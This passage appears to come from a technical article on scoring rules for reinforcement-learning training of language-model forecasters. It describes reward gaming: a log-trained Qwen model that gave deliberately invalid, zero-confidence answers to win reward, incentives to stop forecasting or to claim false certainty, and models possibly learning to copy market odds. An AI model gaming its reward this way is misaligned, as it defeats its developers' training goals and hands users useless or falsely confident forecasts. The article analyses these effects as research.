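| Sees neither toss | Always 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads has a 60 percent chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |

Seeing the first toss gives a forecaster information, which makes the forecasts vary with the outcome. The false belief about the coin adds bias, which pushes the forecasts consistently in one direction. The unrelated toss adds noise, which makes the forecasts vary independently of the outcome, and the noisy forecaster does worse than one who sees nothing.

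For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume a hidden, normally distributed variable Z* with variance 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, Z. Then:

- bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z*;
- noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

The forecaster is unaware of any bias or noise and reports Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fitting this model to two groups of forecasters on the same questions shows how much each component contributes to the difference in their Brier scores. The components interact, so each one's contribution depends on the order in which they change, and Satopää and colleagues average over all six orders.

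Turtel and colleagues, including Satopää, compared each trained model with the untrained one. The table shows how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
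| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reducing bias was the largest source of improvement, or tied for the largest, under every rule. Log and Brier training each improved the modeled score by about 10 percent. The rest of the improvement came from less noise with log training and from extracting more information with Brier training. These are estimates from a fitted model, and their totals differ from the observed improvements by one to two percentage points.

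### Three more runs

Turtel and colleagues then trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, changing only the random seed. This table compares the averages with the original results.

| Measure | Log, original | Log, mean of three | Brier, original | Brier, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1653 | 0.1651 | 0.1648 | 0.1662 |
| Log score | −0.5132 | −0.5126 | −0.5185 | −0.5242 |
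| ECE | 0.0434 | 0.0426 | 0.0568 | 0.0655 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.7407 | 0.7395 | 0.7511 | 0.7395 |

The ranking on the Brier score reversed, and the Brier-trained model's lead in AUC disappeared. Both changes are unsurprising given how much the runs varied. The three Brier-trained models had Brier scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than that among the log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) rules in the original comparison, so the results don't reliably rank those four rules on accuracy.

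Log training's advantage on the log score held up better. All three log-trained models outscored every Brier-trained model; the worst of them scored −0.5184 and the best Brier-trained model −0.5195. If the reward made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20, which is only suggestive because the log score is one measure picked from several. The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, but the individual runs overlapped.

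The difference in error profile also persisted. With the three seeds pooled, Brier training gained 2.5 percent over log training through information, but lost 2.3 percent through noise and 1.2 percent through bias. Under the fitted model, each difference has a probability above 99.9 percent. That probability depends on the model's assumptions and comes from three seeds per rule and one set of questions, so confidence that the same differences would appear in another dataset should be lower.

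In this model, a forecaster can have more information without a better AUC. Satopää and colleagues show that a forecaster with information γ and noise δ who corrected for known bias and noise would do as well as a noise-free forecaster with information γ²/(γ + δ). Extra information raises this ratio and extra noise lowers it, so the two can cancel and leave the ranking of events no better.

The evidence on the other three rules is weaker because Turtel and colleagues ran each only once. Beta(8,8) had a worse Brier score and calibration error than any of the six additional models, so its poor performance is probably not due to chance. The noise estimates for the spherical and Beta(2,8) models changed sign depending on whether the analysis used one forecast per question, the median of five or all five. The differences in response length also come from single runs.

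### Other comparisons of log and Brier training

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the Brier reward made training more stable than the log score did. Mantic preferred the Brier reward for this reason. They suggest that its bounded range could make the gradient estimates less noisy, but they published no log-trained results and did not test whether the bound was responsible. A bounded reward also limits the differences in score that the optimizer learns from. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with a log penalty capped at 6.9 and reported no instability.

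Mantic's setup differed from theirs in how the model produced a forecast. Separate research agents gathered information on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", and GPT-OSS-120B received a summary of what they found. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, giving each a weight and a probability distribution over dates. The weighted combination of these distributions gave the probability that the event would occur before the deadline. Training used groups of eight and batches of 64, with rewards centered but not standardized.

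Jeen and Aitchison tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. They used the platform's baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for answering 50 percent every time and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models in the test. A version without the research or the scenario tools gained only about 3 points. The 7-point gain shows that a model trained on the Brier reward can improve substantially on a log measure, but because the comparison is with the model before training, it isn't evidence that Brier training works better than log training.

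The log score has a more serious weakness when the model also chooses the answer it rates. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for misjudged confidence. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right, and the model reports p as its confidence. With the Brier penalty, the average reward is p², which always rises with p. With the log penalty, it is p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0. If the model's best answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, giving it yields an average reward of −0.27, so the model gets a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer instead.

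This happened in a small experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. After log training, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every task, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. After Brier training, it was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages, log training did not cause this collapse but still did somewhat worse than Brier training, with accuracy of 59.5 percent against 62.1 percent and ECE of 0.07 against 0.03. A model forecasting a fixed yes-or-no event cannot do this, because it cannot replace the event with one that is sure to fail.

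### Matching the rule to the use

Choosing a scoring rule is an old problem in judging forecasters. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, noted that there was little guidance on the choice. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, applied a wide range of rules to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly with the rule, so they recommend choosing one to suit the domain. Developers can train a model with one rule and evaluate it with another.

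The Brier reward is a reasonable default for a forecaster with many users whose decisions are unknown, because it weights all thresholds equally. It also needs no floor, and Ye and colleagues show that a floor can make the log score improper. The Brier reward is also the safer choice when the model picks its own answer.

The Brier score penalizes errors on rare events very lightly. Reporting 1 percent for an event with a 0.1 percent chance overstates the risk tenfold, which could ruin an insurance price, yet it adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss. It adds 0.0067 to the expected log loss, about 40 times as much as an error of the same absolute size at 50 percent. This is a strong theoretical argument for using the log score in work on rare risks, though a floor at 0.001 removes any incentive to distinguish risks below that level. A test of 965 news questions provides little evidence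 about such events.

Log training also suits people who act on individual forecasts, since log-trained models were less noisy and had better log scores. Brier-trained models had more information, which could make them more useful to someone who combines forecasts. Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, as Satopää and colleagues found for human forecasters in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021). In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained model.

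However, the Brier-trained models were still noisier in the analysis of the three extra seeds, which had already averaged five forecasts per question. Averaging repeated answers from one model must therefore leave some of the noise, and removing it may require combining different models. Mantic's best five-forecast combination used two forecasts from its Brier-trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Nobody has tested whether a log-trained model would have worked as well in place of the Brier-trained one.

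The case for the spherical score is weaker. It is bounded like the Brier reward and gives slightly more weight to probabilities near the middle of the scale. In the one available run, it did not lead on any measure of forecast quality when Turtel and colleagues pooled the five forecasts for each question or took their median. With one forecast per question, it led narrowly on its own score and on the Beta(8,8) score. Its responses were short, which would save money if the same happened in other runs.

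A beta rule makes sense when everyone acts at a similar probability threshold. If failing to prepare for an event is four times as bad as preparing needlessly, the right threshold is 20 percent, where Beta(2,8) centers its weight. Buja and colleagues expect such tailoring to help most with simple models that cannot fit the whole probability range, and less with flexible ones. Large language models are very flexible, so they may benefit less. Turtel and colleagues found that Beta(2,8) training produced the best Beta(2,8) score only when they evaluated one forecast per question. A developer should therefore check that a tailored reward beats the Brier reward on the actual decision before adopting it.

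## Bounding the log penalty and scoring invalid answers

A model that writes its forecast as text can write "0%". If the event happens, the log score is minus infinity. The group's mean reward is then also minus infinity, which leaves every advantage in the group undefined, so training on the log score requires a limit on the penalty. Under any scoring rule, training also requires a reward for responses that contain no usable probability, because the rule does not define one.

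### One confident miss in a batch

Even finite penalties can dominate a batch. In one example group of eight rollouts, seven report 0.05 for an event, the eighth reports one in a million, and the event happens. In a second, more ordinary group, four rollouts report 0.6, four report 0.8, and the event also happens. The sum of the absolute values of a group's centered advantages is a rough measure of how strongly the group affects the model's update. The last column divides the first group's sum by the second's.

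| Rule | Reward of the extreme report | Its centered advantage | Pull, in ordinary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, no limit | −13.8 | −9.47 | 16.5 |
| Log, limit of 0.001 | −6.9 | −3.42 | 5.9 |
| Log, limit of 0.01 | −4.6 | −1.41 | 2.4 |
| Brier | −1.0 | −0.09 | 0.4 |

Without a limit on the log penalty, a single forecast of one in a million for an event that happens gives its group as much influence on the update as about 16 ordinary questions, or half of a 32-question batch. Under the Brier reward, the same group has less influence than an ordinary one, because forecasts of 0.05 and one in a million receive almost the same penalty when the event happens.

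An honest forecaster rarely makes such misses. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the variance of the log score is q(1 − q)·(ln(p/(1 − p)))². When reports are honest (p = q), the variance never exceeds 0.44, but reporting 0.001 for an event with a 5 percent chance raises it to 2.3. The reward is therefore noisiest while the model is overconfident, often at the start of training.

### Limiting the report

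The safest way to keep the log score is to move extreme reports to the nearest end of a fixed range before scoring them. Turtel and colleagues used a range of 0.001 to 0.999, so reports of 0 and 0.0004 get the same score as a report of 0.001.

This rule is still proper, but it is strictly proper only when the true probability lies inside the range, where the honest report is the only best one. If the true probability is 0.0004, the honest report ties for best with every other report from 0 to 0.001, because they all count as 0.001. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging with Confidence* that the best policy under this reward matches the true probability when both are limited to the same range. Their models estimated how likely an annotator was to prefer one chatbot response to another.

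Training gives such a model no reason to write 0.001 instead of 0. A developer should therefore apply the same limits to the forecasts that people see, or a test with the unlimited log score may return minus infinity.

Bereket and Leskovec bounded the penalty by restricting the reports, asking their gene-experiment model for a percentage between 1 and 99. On a coarse scale, the limit can change which rating is best for a given probability. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to rate its confidence in trivia answers from 0 to 10, with a limit of 0.001. Their reward treats a rating of 0 as a probability of 0.001 and a rating of 1 as 0.1. As a result, 0 is the best rating only for probabilities below about 2.2 percent, whereas simple rounding would use 0 for any probability below 5 percent.

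The text of the same paper limits the confidence at both ends, but the printed formula for a wrong answer is log(min(1 − p, 1 − ε)), which is still minus infinity when the confidence p is 1. This is probably a notation error. Scoring reported probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 against both outcomes would reveal the same mistake in code.

The choice of range also depends on how reliable the recorded outcomes are. If a resolver gets 1 percent of outcomes wrong in each direction, an impossible event is recorded as happening 1 percent of the time, and a report of 1 percent gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyzes this problem for true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. When some labels are wrong, a forecaster who keeps every report away from 0 and 1 can get a better log score than one who reports the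 true probabilities. Completing the calculation gives a best limit of roughly twice the error rate, or 0.02 here, but the average gain is only about 0.0002.

A training limit of 0.02 would make honest reports of up to about 1 percent optimal again despite the wrong labels, but it would also remove any incentive to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one.

### Flooring the probability of what happened

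A slightly different limit makes the log score improper. Instead of limiting the report, the code raises only the probability that the report gave to the realized outcome:

score = ln max(probability given to what happened, ε).

The worst score is ln ε, the same as with a limited report. But lowering a report from ε to 0 improves the score if the event does not happen and leaves the penalty unchanged if it does. The table shows the expected scores with ε = 0.001 for an event whose true probability is 0.2 percent.

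| Report | Unlimited log score | Limited report | Floored outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −0.0148 | −0.0138 |
| 0.0005 | −0.0157 | −0.0148 | −0.0143 |
| 0.001 | −0.0148 | −0.0148 | −0.0148 |
| 0.002 (honest) | −0.0144 | −0.0144 | −0.0144 |
| 0.005 | −0.0156 | −0.0156 | −0.0156 |

Only the floored rule favors a report of 0 over the honest one.

Ye and colleagues prove that the floored score is improper by considering an event whose probability δ is below ε. If the event happens, reports of δ and 0 both earn ln ε. If it does not, the honest report of δ earns ln(1 − δ) and the report of 0 earns 0. Reporting 0 instead of δ therefore gains −(1 − δ)·ln(1 − δ) on average, which is positive. With δ = 0.0005, the gain is about 0.0005.

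The problem extends above the floor. For δ of at least ε, the honest report averages δ ln δ + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), and a report of 0 averages δ ln ε. Certainty wins when

δ·ln(δ/ε) < −(1 − δ)·ln(1 − δ).

For small δ the right side is almost exactly δ, so the condition becomes ln(δ/ε) < 1, or δ < e·ε, where e is about 2.718. Solving the exact condition gives a threshold of 0.27 percent for a floor of 0.001 and 2.7 percent for a floor of 0.01. The best report is 0 when δ is below the threshold and δ itself when it is above, so the best report jumps from 0 to the threshold as δ crosses it. The same happens near 1.

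The incentive to claim certainty is weak. The gain peaks when δ equals the floor and is then about as large as the floor, so with a floor of 0.001 training noise may hide it completely. A floor of 0.01 is a more serious mistake because it favors calling a 1-in-40 risk impossible. Limiting the report avoids the problem in both cases and has no extra downside. Ye and colleagues used a floor of 0.001 in their log-score comparison runs.

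### Using a bounded rule instead

The simplest alternative is the Brier reward. Li and colleagues compared it with the log reward, limited at 0.001, by training models on 50,000 comparisons with one label each. Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. On 1,000 test comparisons with ten labels each, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.088 after Brier training and 0.114 after log training. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.102 and 0.147.

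Li and colleagues suggest that large penalties for extreme errors made log training less stable, which fits Mantic's experience. But they trained with GRPO, and its standardization can also change which report training favors, so the limit on the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Turtel and colleagues did not standardize, and they found log training competitive with Brier training under the same limit.

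A developer who wants to penalize overconfidence more than the Brier reward does, but still wants a bounded penalty, can choose a rule between the Brier and log rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, define a family of such rules called Underconfidence-k for models that state confidence in their own answers. The weight function at confidence c is proportional to 1/(1 + k − kc), so errors near full confidence count 1 + k times as much as errors near zero. With k = 4, a fully confident answer scores 1 if right and −1.69 if wrong, compared with 1 and −1 under the corresponding Brier version.

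If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 loses 0.081 on average with k = 4, while reporting 0.5 loses 0.049. Under the Brier reward, either report loses 0.04. Reporting 0.7 is still best, but in experiments on factual and mathematical questions, Tan and colleagues found that rules of this kind tended to leave models less confident than other rules did. For event forecasts, the asymmetry would also depend on the question's wording, since "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" reverse the roles of 0 and 1. Averaging the rule with its mirror image would remove that dependence and keep the rule bounded and strictly proper.

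### Answers with no usable probability

Some responses run out of space before giving a forecast, and others give a number above 1 or no number at all. If the reward for such a response is too high, refusing to forecast becomes worthwhile. For an event with probability q, an honest forecast earns an average Brier reward of −q(1 − q). If an unusable answer earned −0.2, the best policy would be to give one whenever q was between 0.28 and 0.72.

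Any reward below −0.25 for unusable answers would keep a calibrated forecaster from refusing, but a model in training is not yet calibrated. A model that reports 0.99 for events with a 70 percent chance averages −0.294. If unusable answers earned −0.26, training would encourage this model to stop giving probabilities. Setting their reward at or below the worst valid score prevents this, because an unusable answer then never scores higher than a valid forecast in the same group.

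The systems described so far all follow this principle, and so does *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a setup for training on events that have not yet happened. The table lists the values.

| Reward | Worst valid score | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, log | −6.9 | −8 |
| Same, Brier | −1.0 | −1 |
| Same, spherical | 0.001 | 0 |
| Same, Beta(2,8) | −0.8 | −1 |
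| Same, Beta(8,8) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Han and colleagues, Brier | −1 | −1 |
| Li and colleagues, 1 minus squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Same, log | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, log rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Ye and colleagues, Brier from −2 to 0 | −2 | −2, less format penalties |
| Same, log | −6.9 | −6.9, less format penalties |

On the ordinary log scale, the −3 in *Rewarding Doubt* corresponds to about −13.8, far harsher than the −8 that Turtel and colleagues chose. Giving invalid answers the worst valid score is already enough to make valid answers optimal. Li and colleagues prove that any chance of an unusable answer then lowers the expected reward of the best policy.

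Giving unusable answers a very low reward can make training reinforce bad forecasts, because each unusable answer lowers the mean for its whole group. Suppose six of eight rollouts report 0.7, one reports 0.3, one is unusable, and the event happens. With the log reward and a value of −8 for the unusable answer, the 0.3 report has an advantage of +0.21, so training reinforces the worst usable forecast in the group. If the eighth rollout had also reported 0.7, that advantage would have been −0.74. With the Brier reward and a value of −1, the unusable answer raises the 0.3 report's advantage only from −0.35 to −0.24.

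On average this does not bias the forecasts, because the unusable answer raises the advantage of every valid report by the same amount. The 0.7 report's advantage still exceeds the 0.3 report's by as much as before. But the unusable answer adds noise, and its effect is twice as large in a group of four as in a group of eight. If every rollout in a group is unusable, the penalty provides no training signal.

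Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the values they assign to unusable answers shift the group mean by different amounts under different rules, but they expect little effect because such answers were rare. In testing, at most 0.27 percent of any model's answers were unusable. Ye and colleagues counted 3 unusable forecasts out of 3,188 after centered Brier training and 13 after centered log training. A Brier run with standardized rewards produced 121, despite using the same penalties.

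### When a format penalty leaves the optimum alone

AlphaBet also penalizes faults that do not make an answer unusable. It subtracts a third of a point if the answer is not valid JSON (a standard data format), a third if its probabilities are not numbers, and a third if they do not add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. It subtracts up to half a point for calls to tools that do not exist, in proportion to their share of all calls.

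Ye and colleagues show when such charges are harmless. The total objective is the expected forecasting score plus a format term that is never positive. Suppose some policy θ* achieves the best possible forecasting score and also passes every check. Then for any policy θ,

total(θ) ≤ forecast(θ) ≤ forecast(θ*) = total(θ*).

The best total therefore equals the best forecasting score, and the policies that reach it are exactly the best forecasters with no format faults.

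The argument fails if the format requirements conflict with good forecasting. Suppose a check subtracted 0.05 from the reward for any probability that was not a multiple of 10 percent. For an event with a 75 percent chance, rounding to 0.7 or 0.8 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0025, so the model would get a higher reward by rounding. AlphaBet's checks do not create this conflict.

Even then, the argument applies only to the optimum, and the penalty can still change the path of training. A response with no tool calls automatically passes AlphaBet's tool check, while a model that got one tool name in five wrong would lose 0.1 per forecast. That is more than the 0.08 that the informative article in the earlier example is worth on AlphaBet's scale, so training could favor less research until the model learned the right names.

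### Learning from tomorrow's events

FutureWorld applies the −1 penalty in live training. Each evening, Han and colleagues collect yes-or-no questions from 72 websites and keep 500 that should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. About 24 hours later the system looks up the outcomes, assigns the Brier rewards and updates the model. The outcomes do not exist when the model forecasts, so its searches cannot reveal them.

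Han and colleagues trained three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, using GRPO with four rollouts per question. They tested each starting model and its eight daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

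The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better forecasting. Small models may also have learned to give usable answers more often, and the search tool did not block prediction markets, so the models could have learned to look up the odds. Over five days of observation, the system also discarded about 36 percent of questions because it could not find an outcome at the scheduled time. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the Brier reward trains the models to report the probability among events that resolve promptly, which may not be the probability a user wants.

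## Learning from one outcome per question

The single outcome of a training question often gives a worse report a higher score than the honest one. For example, if an event's true probability is 0.7, a rollout that reports 0.8 will outscore one that reports 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier reward of 0.7 | Brier reward of 0.8 | Lead of the honest report |
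|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.64 | +0.15 |

The worse report scores better 70 percent of the time, by 0.05. The honest report scores better by 0.15 the rest of the time, and only this larger margin puts it ahead on average, by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

### How many questions it takes

Let a report miss the true probability q by d, so that p = q + d. Its Brier reward is

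−(p − y)² = −d² + 2d(y − q) − (y − q)².

The first term is the penalty for the error. Centering removes the last term, which is luck that every report on the question shares. The middle term is also luck, but centering cannot remove it because it depends on the report. When an event happens, this term raises the reward of every report that was too high.

The honest report has d = 0, so its lead over the other report is d² − 2d(y − q). Since y averages q, the lead averages d². The standard deviation of y is √(q(1 − q)), so the lead's standard deviation is 2d√(q(1 − q)) for a positive d. In the example, the lead averages 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large.

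Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is the noise divided by √n. The lead reaches two standard errors when

n = 16q(1 − q)/d²,

which is 16 × 0.21/0.01 = 336 questions. Halving the error quadruples the number, so telling 0.7 from 0.75 takes 1,344 questions and telling it from 0.71 takes 33,600.

The total Brier reward for a fixed report over such questions depends only on how many of the events happen. The honest report of 0.7 earns a higher total than the 0.8 report if the share of events that happen is below 0.75, the midpoint between the two. The 0.8 report is still ahead 38 percent of the time after ten questions, 11 percent after 100, and about 2 percent after 336.

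The questions can differ, as long as one change to the model would correct the error on all of them. If q(1 − q) averages 0.15, a training set of 7,076 questions is enough to reveal a uniform overestimate of about 2 percentage points. An error that affects only 200 of them, say those about central banks, must be about 11 points to be as easy to detect. This may partly explain why training mostly reduced bias in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, although they did not test that explanation.

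### More rollouts or more questions

More rollouts on the same question do not remove outcome noise, because they all share one outcome. If half of a group reports 0.7 and half reports 0.8, the Brier reward for 0.7 minus the reward for 0.8 is −0.05 if the event happens and +0.15 if it doesn't, whether the group has two members or 2,000. Extra rollouts reduce only the random variation in which reports the model samples.

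The next table separates the two effects for a policy that reports 0.7 and 0.8 equally often. It shows how many questions it takes for the average centered update to favor 0.7 by two standard errors.

| Rollouts per question | Questions needed | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 676 | 1,352 |
| 4 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 8 | 348 | 2,784 |
| 16 | 339 | 5,424 |
| Unlimited | 336 | Unlimited |

With two rollouts, half of the groups contain the same report twice and provide no signal. Going from eight rollouts to 16 doubles the computation and saves nine questions. A real model spreads its reports more widely, so larger groups help it somewhat more than the table suggests. Larger groups also make sense when new questions are scarce or expensive to prepare.

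Developers differ widely in how many questions they use per update and how many rollouts they give each one. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training open models on prediction-market questions, uses few questions per update and many rollouts for each. The last column below shows the 0.7 versus 0.8 example applied to each batch, assuming that the stated batch sizes count questions and ignoring sampling variation.

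| System | Questions per update | Rollouts per question | Honest report's lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting with RL* | 16 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Turtel and colleagues | 32 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Mantic | 64 | 8 | 0.9 |
| AlphaBet | 64 | 16 | 0.9 |

No single update in any of these systems could reliably identify the better report, so learning has to accumulate over many updates. In the simplified update described earlier, with a step size of 10 and no noise, 23 updates make the honest report ten times as likely as one that is off by 0.1. With one question per update, noise would make the worse report end up more likely in about 30 percent of runs. Averaging 32 questions in each update reduces that to well under 1 percent.

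A lower learning rate can replace the larger batch. In the same simplified model, dividing the step size by 32 and making 736 updates of one question each gives the same result as 23 updates of 32 questions each, which also use 736 outcomes.

In its guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic reports that batches above 64 tended to destabilize training. This does not follow from the noise calculation, and Mantic gives no cause. Groups of eight rollouts were enough for Mantic because different reports almost always earn different Brier rewards, so rollouts rarely tie.

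Like adding rollouts, a second pass over the training questions reuses the same outcomes. The Thinking Machines recipe makes two passes over 1,024 questions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average reward on validation questions rose from 0.800 to 0.826 in the first pass, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0.75. It fell to 0.807 halfway through the second pass and ended at 0.829. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, and suggests stopping early.

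The recipe's data contain 3,587 training questions before the cap of 1,024, so a developer could replace the second pass with fresh questions. But those 3,587 questions come from only 613 events. For example, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid supplies three questions, one on each team winning and one on a tie, and only one can resolve yes. The number of events is therefore a better guide to how much independent evidence the data contain than the number of questions.

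### Several forecast dates for one event

Forecasting the same event on several dates also reuses an outcome, but the luck differs between dates. Let q₁ be the probability on an early date and q₂ the probability on a later one. Then

y − q₁ = (y − q₂) + (q₂ − q₁).

The second bracket is the news that arrived between the two dates. It is uncorrelated with the luck that remains afterward, so the covariance between the luck at the two dates equals the variance of the later luck, which is the average of q₂(1 − q₂). If no news arrives, the luck is the same at both dates, and the second forecast adds no information about an error that both forecasts share.

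Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance a month ahead, and a week ahead the chance has moved to either 90 or 10 percent. The model's reports are 0.1 too high on both dates. These are the numbers of events needed to expose the error at two standard errors:

| Training data | Events | Forecasting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early date only | 400 | 400 |
| Late date only | 144 | 144 |
| One date per event, half early and half late | 272 | 272 |
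| Both dates for every event | 208 | 416 |

Although each event supplies two tasks when both dates are used, the number of events falls by only about a quarter, rather than half, compared with an even mix of single dates.

The comparison in AlphaBet has this structure. For the single-date version, Ye and colleagues spread the events evenly over early, middle and late dates. The multi-date version added 2,937 tasks on the same events, which are worth much less than 2,937 new events would be. Its advantage was largest on early forecasts, so it may also have learned how forecasts should change as news arrives, which it would not learn from noise reduction alone.

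Late forecasts give the clearest signal because little uncertainty remains, but a model trained only on them would get no training in forecasting far ahead. The Thinking Machines recipe instead keeps only the earliest snapshot of each market, when the model has the least information and the reward is generally noisiest.

### What the scoring rule can change

Changing the rule does not reduce outcome noise for small errors. Under any smooth proper rule, the score changes with slope (y − p)w(p), where w is the weight function. For a small error d, the honest report's lead therefore has

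- an average of about ½w(q)d², and
- a standard deviation of about w(q)·d·√(q(1 − q)).

Doubling a reward doubles both its signal and its noise, so the weight cancels when the signal is divided by the noise. The ratio is d/(2√(q(1 − q))) for every rule, which again gives 16q(1 − q)/d² questions.

The rules begin to differ as forecast errors grow. For a 70 percent event, the Brier reward needs 336 questions to distinguish the honest report from either 0.6 or 0.8. The log score needs about 308 for the overconfident 0.8 and 351 for the underconfident 0.6. To distinguish the honest report from 0.99, the log score needs about 20 questions and the Brier reward about 40. The log score therefore exposes overconfidence sooner, but it also produces the very large penalties that make a limit necessary.

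The rules also weight questions differently when a batch mixes probabilities. The combined signal is clearest when each question is weighted by the inverse of its noise variance, 1/(q(1 − q)), which is exactly the log score's weight function. Suppose half of the questions have a true probability of 50 percent and half of 5 percent, and every report is 1 percentage point too high. Detecting the error takes about 24,000 questions under the Brier reward and 13,000 under the log score. This could help explain why log-trained models made less noisy forecasts than Brier-trained ones, but nobody has tested the connection.

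### Arithmetic answers turned into coin flips

The true probability of a real event is rarely known, so it is hard to measure how much the noise slows learning. Levy (2025) avoided this problem with arithmetic in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford master's-level thesis from October 2025, posted in June 2026 with a note added that October.

Levy took word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and kept those with answers from 25 to 75. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B then trained in one of three ways:

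- In regular training, the reward was the negative squared error from the correct answer, plus a reward for the right format.
- In randomized training, the answer served as a probability. A problem with the answer 70 got a target of 100 with probability 0.7 and a target of 0 otherwise.
- In format-only training, the model got no reward for accuracy.

For any given problem, the averages of the first two rewards differ only by a constant, so the same answer maximizes both. Any difference in learning should therefore come from noise or from how the optimizer handles it.

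After 512 examples, accuracy was about 75 percent with regular training and about 67.5 percent with format-only training. Randomized training averaged about 65 percent over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In an earlier pair of runs that differed only in the coin flips, one ended close to regular training and the other close to format-only training.

Levy concludes that the coin flips usually did harm. The gap to regular training is four standard deviations, which is convincing. The gap to format-only training is only one, so the model may have learned nothing useful from the flips. That would be unsurprising with so few examples. Detecting a consistent 10-point error on 50 percent questions takes 400 questions, and arithmetic mistakes are seldom consistent.

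A larger flaw in the experiment is that training used the original GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. This division can change which answer is best when outcomes are random, though not when the correct answer is fixed. The randomized model therefore faced a distorted incentive as well as noise, and the results cannot separate their effects. In the later note, Levy regrets not removing the division and writes that this weakens the outcome-based results.

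The same caveat applies to an experiment on real events. Levy trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could make at most five calls per question to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. They consistently ended up answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributes this to the noise of single outcomes, although noise alone does not make 50 percent the best report on average.

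### Market prices as labels

Levy had more success after replacing outcomes with Polymarket prices, treating each price as the true probability. With price m as the label, a Brier-style reward for forecast p is −(p − m)². If m equals the true probability q, forecasting q earns the highest reward on every question, so the noise from outcomes disappears.

The training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, each with a short news summary written by another model. For a forecast p and market price m, the reward was m·ln p + (1 − m)·ln(1 − p), with a minimum of −5. This is the expected log score if the market price is the true probability. Each of three Qwen2.5 models was trained in two separate runs, with one pass through the questions per run.

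| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

Always answering 50 percent would score −0.69 regardless of the prices. All three Qwen models started out worse than that, and Claude was only slightly better. Some of the improvement probably came from eliminating gross errors. The best and the worst of the six runs both came from the 7B model, so the table gives no basis for ranking the model sizes.

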